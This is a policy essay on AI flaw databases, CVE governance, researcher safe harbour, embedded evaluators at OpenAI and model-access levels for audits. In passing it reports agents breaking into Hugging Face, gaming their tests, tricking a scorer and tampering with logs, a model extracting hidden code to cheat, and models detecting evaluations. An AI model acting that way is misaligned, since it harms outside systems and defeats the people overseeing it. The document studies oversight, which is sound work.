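NIST is considering larger changes to the NVD. In August 2026 it asked the public for comments by 13 October on seven topics, from how it distributes data to what the database should become. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) says NIST wants to know whether the existing identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* also announces V-etalon, an AI tool that will help fill in records. One public response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposes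 four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system.

None of the seven topics is specifically about failures of AI models. Yet the flaw-reporting bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would give NIST a voluntary programme for those failures. NIST, which can't keep up with software bugs, would then receive reports that take longer to check. Congress could reduce the risk by funding the programme separately for several years. It could also specify in the law who tests each report and how quickly, since the inspector general's staff found no such requirements for the NVD.

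An AI database may start small, but automated tests like those in AVID could fill it quickly. The operators would need to decide early which reports people should review, and show users which ones nobody has examined.

### Who would host a global record

People around the world depend on the American databases. Users in Thailand had no vote when NIST cut back its analysis in April 2026. ThaiCERT, the national response team, told its readers about the change in *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* (2026).

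If one organisation hosts the database, everybody uses the same name for each flaw, and that organisation can settle disputes. But a lapsed contract or a political decision in one country can stop the service for everyone.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a partial alternative, the European Vulnerability Database, in 2025. It gives vulnerabilities its own identifiers, shows the matching CVE numbers and draws much of its information from CVE and other existing sources. It would help Europeans find old records if the American sites went offline, but it could not fully replace the supply of new records without many more people to assign numbers.

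CVE shares the work within one system. "Roots" recruit, train and supervise the numbering authorities, and Top-Level Roots oversee everyone below them and settle disputes. On 3 December 2026 ENISA joined CISA and MITRE as the third Top-Level Root, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. European authorities can choose to move to its supervision. In August, ENISA had 20 authorities under it, 8 of which had moved from MITRE.

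This arrangement gives Europe a say in the rules. SQLite's experience suggests that nearby supervisors could also be useful, since somebody has to notice when an authority hasn't contacted a developer. But the arrangement doesn't end the dependence on American money, because CISA was still the sole sponsor in April 2026. It would be fairer for several governments to share the cost and keep complete copies of the records, so that any of them could take over.

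CIRCL, Luxembourg's response centre, launched a looser system called GCVE in 2025, in which authorities issue their own numbers without waiting for a central body to allocate them. No single failure can stop it, but two authorities can give the same flaw different numbers, which somebody then has to connect. This would be a serious drawback for transferable AI flaws, which already lack common names.

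Few organisations from outside North America and Europe help run CVE. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, lists nine members of CVE's Council of Roots, which coordinates the supervisors. Four are American (MITRE, CISA, Google and Red Hat), four are European, including ENISA, and one is Japanese (JPCERT/CC). The CVE Board's August 2026 minutes show that CISA also has at least three people on the board.

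Japan is the only country on the list outside those two regions. China's absence matters especially for AI, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI make widely used open-weight models. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the government within two days. They also forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If regulators applied those rules to model flaws, a researcher in Beijing could warn an American developer but not a global coordinator. But DeepSeek replied to CERT/CC about two jailbreaks in 2025, so cooperation on individual cases is possible without a formal role for China.

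Wider membership would also make the records more complete, because a local organisation can take reports in the local language and judge whether a news story is credible. But counts would then depend on which countries had such an organisation, so a country that opened one would at first appear to become more dangerous. Labelling each record with how it was reported would help readers allow for this.

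McGregor's team has built tools for reporting in several languages, but people still have to read the reports and reply to those who sent them. ENISA's Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho told Infosecurity Magazine that his agency had only "a very small team" for its CVE work, even though the agency serves some of the richest countries in the world. Poorer countries would probably need outside money to hire people who could test models as well as translate forms.

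## Permission to test AI systems and to publish what is found

People with the skill and money to test a model may still lack permission. A developer's terms of service can stop uninvited researchers from testing, and a contract can stop invited evaluators from publishing their findings.

### Researchers who test without an invitation

A researcher who wants to know whether a stranger can persuade a pharmacy's chatbot to reveal a customer's prescriptions has to try it. The attempt looks like an attack in the developer's logs, and the terms of service probably forbid it. A 2024 post on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, noted that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited such research.

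The most likely penalty is losing the account. According to the post, companies revealed little about how they enforced their terms, and researchers had no formal way to appeal a suspension. A suspension also interrupts the researcher's other work, so a doctoral student who relies on one model might sensibly avoid testing its safeguards. Attackers have less to lose, because they can often open another account.

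Researchers who test AI systems also risk being taken to court under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking, and security researchers have faced legal action under it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT by probing it for evidence. A dispute between two large companies is weak evidence of the risk to an academic, but few academics could afford to fight such a case.

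These risks also affect how people disclose flaws. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* quotes Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, the non-profit behind AVID. He complained that people find problems, but only public "gotcha" moments have any effect. A researcher who fears a ban has another reason to post a flaw anonymously on social media, where the developer can't easily ask how to reproduce it.

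### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

Shayne Longpre, who later helped to design FLARE-AI, wrote the post with seven colleagues to introduce an open letter and a paper. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, which asked AI companies for a safe harbour made up of two voluntary promises:

- The **legal safe harbour** is a promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules.
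- The **technical safe harbour** is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the same research.

Researchers need both promises, because with only one they could still be sued or lose the account they need for testing. The proposal covered every kind of flaw, including outputs that the terms of service ban, so it would have protected tests for wrong doses as well as for leaked prescriptions. In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service.

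If a company disputed a researcher's good faith, someone would judge the research after it was done. Companies could therefore still act against criminals posing as researchers. But an honest researcher would have to start without being sure that the protection applied.

Some companies already offered part of this in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had legal protections for research into security problems such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the researcher disclosed the results properly, but made no explicit legal promise. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research".

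Developers have since opened programmes for particular types of flaw, such as OpenAI's bounty for safety problems and Anthropic's scheme for cyber jailbreaks, but these permit testing only within their scope. The 2025 proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center still called for general protection, and Transluce's current disclosure policy still includes provisions for companies that offer researchers no safe harbour. Anyone who wants to test whether a flaw transfers to five companies' models must therefore read five sets of terms, any of which may change during the study.

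The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, has proposed that governments extend legal protection to independent testing of AI. A law would be harder to withdraw than a company's promise, and it could remove the threat of a lawsuit even where a company had made no promise. It wouldn't stop companies from banning researchers' accounts unless lawmakers also covered that.

### The request for a copyright exemption

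Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, decides which activities to exempt from Section 1201. Security researchers already had an exemption when a petitioner asked for a similar one for research into AI bias.

The Librarian of Congress refused the request in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, including terms of service and account suspensions, and not from Section 1201, so an exemption would not have removed them. The refusal left researchers without a formal assurance for tests that bypass a technical lock. The next exemptions are due in 2027, but a developer's promise not to suspend accounts would probably matter more to someone who only types questions into a chatbot.

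### Telling a researcher from an attacker

Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same prompt. Suppose, hypothetically, that 950 accounts belonging to attackers and 50 belonging to researchers try to jailbreak a model. An automatic filter that catches 90% of each group would suspend 855 attackers and 45 researchers. The developer could truthfully say that 95% of the suspended accounts belonged to attackers, even though 90% of the researchers had lost their accounts.

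The 2024 proposal suggested expanding the programmes through which companies give researchers access, and having applications reviewed impartially. Reviewers could approve researchers in advance, or at least examine suspensions that seemed unfair. Longpre and his colleagues thought independent third parties could make this workable. Companies' own programmes often failed to respond to applicants, and a company that vets its own critics can reject those it expects to be harshest.

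In the example, if an independent body had approved 40 of the 50 researchers and the developer had exempted them from automatic suspension, the filter would have suspended only nine researchers. But if five attackers had got through the vetting, they could have worked without interruption. The developer could limit the damage by monitoring the approved accounts and excluding the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, from the general exemption.

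Vetting would suit universities and established non-profits better than people with no institution behind them. A parent who asks an AI system an ordinary question and gets a wrong dose doesn't need vetting, because asking breaks no rule. The people most likely to lose out are self-taught testers who attack models deliberately and have no employer to vouch for them. Reviewers could judge them on their earlier reports, but those with no record would still need a way to start.

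### Evaluators who sign an agreement

A developer that chooses its own testers already knows who they are, but the testers then work on its conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts that outside assessors sign before they test unreleased models. The excerpts are illustrative, so a particular assessor may not have signed all of them. They include these terms:

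- Assessors must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval.
- Everything an unreleased model produces is confidential, as is any work the assessor bases on it.
- The terms of the contract are themselves confidential.

OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that several assessors have published their work after such a review. It offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

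The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", so a flaw that an assessor finds in an early version may stay confidential, and out of a public record, if OpenAI never releases that version. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, knowing about the flaw might be of little use to a developer deciding what to test.

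METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). It found that the model cheated on programming tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. OpenAI's legal and communications teams approved the release of this information, which other developers could use.

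METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and therefore advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. An informal understanding may well hold for a finding like this one, which METR considered partly reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour, but OpenAI would have a much stronger reason to block a finding that could stop the launch of a model.

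### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. The report says they took no payment from OpenAI, as quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

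The visit was originally planned for two days. Reuters reports that it grew to six days over three trips, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have based their account on the incomplete set.

The period they examined was also short. Their report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt's post of the same title (2026) says OpenAI defined the scope of the incident as 7–13 July. The first range may be the dates of the records and the second the dates of the attack itself. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking through other systems for two months.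 OpenAI's own report covered all two months, but in less depth.

The researchers had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. With more time on site, the researchers could have read more of the transcripts themselves.

OpenAI then removed non-public information from the report. According to the published version, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The researchers also revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but said that some drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. A contract can't easily remove that pressure, because evaluators who want to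 be invited back have a reason to be tactful.

Even on these terms, the public learned a lot from the 91-page report, which described how agents found a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours, spent days trying to trick the scoring system and tried to tamper with logs. A database editor could turn those details into records for other developers to use.

METR has since called for independently led investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would also look for the root cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. A database could publish a record after the narrower investigation and add the cause after the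 full one.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One source said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators. The sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed at least part of this account.

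Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. This is understandable, but it favours firms that Anthropic finds easy to work with, because a new firm's first reports need Anthropic's approval.

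OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its usual practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. That is narrower than the written approval in the contract excerpts it published in 2025. OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, as in coordinated disclosure. This is one of its seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

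How much a published report helps other developers depends on what counts as confidential. If the pharmacy chatbot gives wrong doses because of one source of training data, the model's developer may regard its choice of data as a trade secret. Other developers would need to know the source to avoid repeating the mistake. With a redacted report, they could still learn that the chatbot gives wrong doses, but they would have to guess the cause.

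The companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to their rivals. One measure under discussion would have employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would stop people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That restriction would protect secrets, but it would also make transferable flaws harder to find, because someone who discovered a weakness at one developer couldn't check for it at another.

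Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September 2026. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. This letter concerns people whom the companies have let in, unlike the 2024 letter, which was a request for companies to tolerate uninvited researchers.

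### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. METR and Transluce were joined by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire, a company that examines what happens inside models. The agreements differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task | Main conditions | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
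| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | What it learns as the work progresses |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour | METR sets its priorities within an agreed scope; a second assessment awaits agreement | Findings, after redaction |
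| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | Findings on released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the restrictions. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

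Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to the company's executives and the same committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is still part of the organisation being examined. A neutral arbitrator would give outsiders more reason to trust decisions about redactions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. This is an improvement on contracts whose own terms are secret. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes further details. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.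 If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also weakens the kind of evidence employees are best placed to provide. An engineer might know that colleagues ignored a warning during a training run. If no document proved this and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, readers would learn only that the assessor had been unable to publish something.

The main criticism is that the access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where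 an assessor might find a problem that nobody had thought to mention.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standard yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's assurance that assessors will see some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. The next few months should show how often OpenAI agrees to requests for more access, at least in Transluce's case.

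The assessors' narrow tasks may matter as much as their limited access. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, but he welcomes them as credible, voluntary first steps.

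Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. If all four assessors did this, readers could compare their terms point by point. The standard doesn't bind OpenAI, though, so an assessor that discloses a restriction may still have to obey it.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

A company that chooses its evaluators can influence their results without editing them or making an explicit threat, because it can invite someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

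Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but he thinks Goodfire's task looks much like ordinary contract work for OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help if they also cover evaluators who later take jobs at the company.

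Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the leading developers to pay into a common fund for assessments, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum. This would make assessors less dependent on any one company. But developers could avoid the strictest assessors if they chose their own, so the fund would work better if an independent body assigned the assessors.

Employees need protection too, since evaluators depend on what employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers before it announced the four assessments. Mowshowitz says the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration, and that the dismissals could discourage others from talking to evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise an "awkward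 overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but employees may decide against speaking to an assessor before that is known. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to.

### What could enter a public database

An open database can accept reports from anyone, but it can't release people from their contracts. The terms above would have these effects on different findings:

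| Finding | What could become public |
|---|---|
| An uninvited researcher finds a flaw in a public chatbot | Everything the researcher saw, though they may lose their account |
| An assessor under the 2025 contract terms finds a flaw in an unreleased model | Only what OpenAI approves |
| Transluce finds a flaw in a released model | The flaw, without any details that OpenAI successfully has redacted |
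| Transluce finds a flaw in an internal-only model | Nothing |
| An employee tells Apollo about a flaw | The flaw, if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The database would therefore have the least information about unreleased models, which may be the most capable and which their developers already use for their own work. A user who found no records for such a model couldn't tell whether it had no known flaws or nobody was free to report them. Developers that let assessors in and allow them to publish would also look worse than those that let nobody in.

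The database could reduce both problems by recording who had tested each model and on what terms. An evaluator could also register a numbered record, as with reserved CVE numbers, giving only the developer, the date and the reason for withholding the rest. The evaluator could add the details when the developer released the model or the confidentiality period ended. Transluce's agreement might forbid even this partial record for an internal-only model, so evaluators would have to negotiate the right to register one before they started work.

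A legal duty to report would be stronger than a negotiated right. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts allows disclosures that the law requires, as long as the assessor tries to keep them limited and confidential. An assessor with such a duty could therefore report a serious flaw to a regulator despite the contract, but the public would learn of it only if the law also required publication. In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They want the registry to become public eventually, but governments would first have to create the body and decide who must report to it.

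## How much model access and data finding flaws requires

An evaluator with full permission to test a model may still see only its answers. Those are enough to discover that a pharmacy's chatbot gives parents the adult dose for their child in 5% of conversations. To find out why, or whether the chatbot makes the same mistake with a medicine nobody thought to ask about, the evaluator may need to see the model's training data, its internal calculations or records of what real parents asked.

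### Levels of model access

"Access" can mean several things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and time to test it. They divide access to the model into three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Use in studying the wrong doses |
|---|---|---|
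| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Measure how often the chatbot gives the adult dose |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities of possible next words and some internal activations, or train the model further on chosen data | Estimate the failure rate from fewer answers |
| White-box | Inspect and change all the activations, and retrain the model towards a goal of the evaluator's choice | Look for the internal step that produces the wrong dose |

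Activations are the numbers a model computes in the layers between its input and its output. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

Black-box access before a model's release can be much better than a customer's access, because the developer may switch off the filters or supply a version without safety training. The evaluator can then tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that a safeguard is hiding.

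Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to words can save many queries. If the chatbot's answer depended on a single word, "five" or "ten" millilitres, and the model gave "ten" a probability of 5%, one query could reveal a failure rate that otherwise takes hundreds of conversations to estimate. Real answers vary in many other words too, so the saving would usually be smaller.

Charnock and colleagues warn that black-box methods have been unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), because the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. White-box methods have revealed dangerous abilities that questioning the model missed.

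### Information and time

Developers can also share what the training data contained, how they set up the product, what their own tests found and how the safeguards work. A developer might disclose only which topics it excluded from the training data, or it might let evaluators search the data. An evaluator who searched it might find thousands of leaflets for adults' medicines but few for children's.

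Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and find only obvious problems. A drawback of longer evaluations is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

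Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three overall levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with limited information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access and more information, for models with significantly greater abilities.
- **AL3** adds white-box access and comprehensive information, for the largest advances or when a decision to release depends on the results.

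All three levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, so the evaluators of the two Claude models had less time than even AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. They matched the levels to the Code's vague standards for "appropriate" access, but others could interpret the Code differently.

An evaluator can have a lot of one kind of access and little of another. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach could read the agents' transcripts, but Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. This meant they couldn't run the model again to see whether it would repeat the behaviour.

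### Can data or compute replace access?

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. Goyal and colleagues tested a related question, namely whether an auditor with less access can make up for it with more data or compute. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose what the auditor is trying to measure.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that plays the part of the auditor and learns from examples with known answers.
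4. Define the resources. Here, these were access (how much of the model the probe sees), data (how many queries it gets) and compute (how many parameters the probe has).
5. Train and score a probe with every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw lines between combinations with equal scores, like the contour lines on a map.

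If a combination of high access and little data is on the same line as one of low access and plenty of data, more data can make up for less access. If a line runs parallel to the access axis, more access makes no difference. Only a researcher with full access and known answers can take these steps, but the results could inform rules for auditors who have neither.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap would be 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

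This result makes sense because a fairness gap is a fact about a model's outputs. More data also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. In the lending example, an auditor who compared 50 decisions from each group would have a standard error of about 0.10, or two-thirds of the gap. With 5,000 decisions from each group, it would be about 0.01. An auditor with only a customer's access could collect that many decisions if the developer allowed enough queries.

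The second task was to catch a developer **swapping answers**. For example, when an auditor asks about an applicant the lending model rejects, the developer might return the model's decision on a similar applicant it accepts. The score was the chance that the probe would rate a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

When the probe was given only predictions, it scored about 0.50, no matter how much data or compute it had. Adding the model's raw numerical score raised this by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains brought the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor who sees every layer could often be wrong. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely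 helped.

The third task was to **detect lies** by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been following instructions to deceive and wrongly answered a question it could otherwise answer correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions. Its average scores, on the same scale, were:

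| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A single hidden layer with 100 transcripts was therefore slightly more useful than 3,000 transcripts without one. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

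The benefit of access also depended on the model. The probe, using only the text, scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on a Mistral model. A rule based on tests of Gemma might give auditors of the Mistral model too little access.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user who stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the scores for Llama and Mistral were about 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data tended to lower scores on the new kinds of lie slightly, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the original kind.

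### What these results show about frontier models

The first two tasks used classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters. The fairness result probably applies to much larger models, because it depends on how averages work. The results for swapped answers are harder to extend, because a language model has many more layers and a developer who wants to deceive an auditor could try to fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than faking an answer.

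The third task used real language models, but the lies were artificial. A probe could have learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, and a model that deceived people without being told to wouldn't leave those traces. The poor results on other lies fit this explanation.

The scores don't set a limit on what auditors can achieve, because a better probe might get more from the same resources. But the contour charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt can expect lower scores.

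All three tasks also tested whether an auditor could measure a known kind of fault, but someone looking for new flaws doesn't know what to measure. In an experiment closer to this situation, cited by Goyal and colleagues, auditors had to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. This is good evidence that deeper access can help in an open-ended search, but it doesn't show which part of the access made the difference.

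Another reason researchers may need more than a model's answers is that some models behave differently during tests. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Looking inside the model might help, as might studying what it does when people use it.

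### What laboratories learn from real conversations

A developer's logs could show how many parents ask about doses, how they word the question and how often the chatbot gets it wrong.

Developers already use automated tools, though imperfect ones, to estimate how many conversations involve therapy or a crisis, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). But for that study, researchers had to ask people to come forward with their own cases through channels that few people saw, even though articles by AI companies indicated that many more users were experiencing psychological harm.

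Outsiders have several substitutes for logs, each with a different weakness. One is simulating users. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using variations on 106 scenarios. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had instructions designed for teenagers. More than 80% of the chatbots showed this effect. Asking each question only once would have missed it, but a simulation can't show how often real teenagers push back.

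Mock and colleagues used companies' APIs, which may lack a finished product's instructions and filters. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) avoids this problem by testing companion chatbots through their public interfaces, without the companies' participation, but its conversations were synthetic.

Researchers can also ask users for their chats. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected real conversations from teenagers under the supervision of an ethics board and produced 3,999 anonymised excerpts, but had to add synthetic examples to cover more kinds of risk. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) instead used Reddit posts and the descriptions that people write when they create roleplay chatbots. It acknowledges that it couldn't report how people interacted with the chatbots.

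Privacy is a good reason not to publish logs. Someone who asks about a medicine may describe an illness, a child and a home town, which could identify the family even without a name. YouthSafe used software to remove identifying details and then checked the excerpts by hand, but checking millions of conversations by hand would be impossible.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* recommends that companies share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The reports would include borderline cases, which could provide early warnings, as near misses do in aviation. Alternatively, the developer could run a researcher's search on its own servers and return only the totals. This would expose less private information, but the researcher would have to trust the developer to run the search honestly.

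Even complete logs would leave out much of the harm. A parent who gives a child the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may take the child to hospital and never mention it in the chat.

### Whether EU law gives researchers these records

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share data with researchers. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in that category. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

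*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways researchers can get data under the Digital Services Act. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks, including risks to public health and minors, or to judge whether OpenAI's precautions are adequate. Under Article 40(12), researchers without this status, including those at non-profits, can obtain data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. The second route probably wouldn't help someone studying wrong doses, because it doesn't cover private conversations.

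To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides whether to request the data. These conditions protect users, but they exclude self-taught testers. Access is also subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

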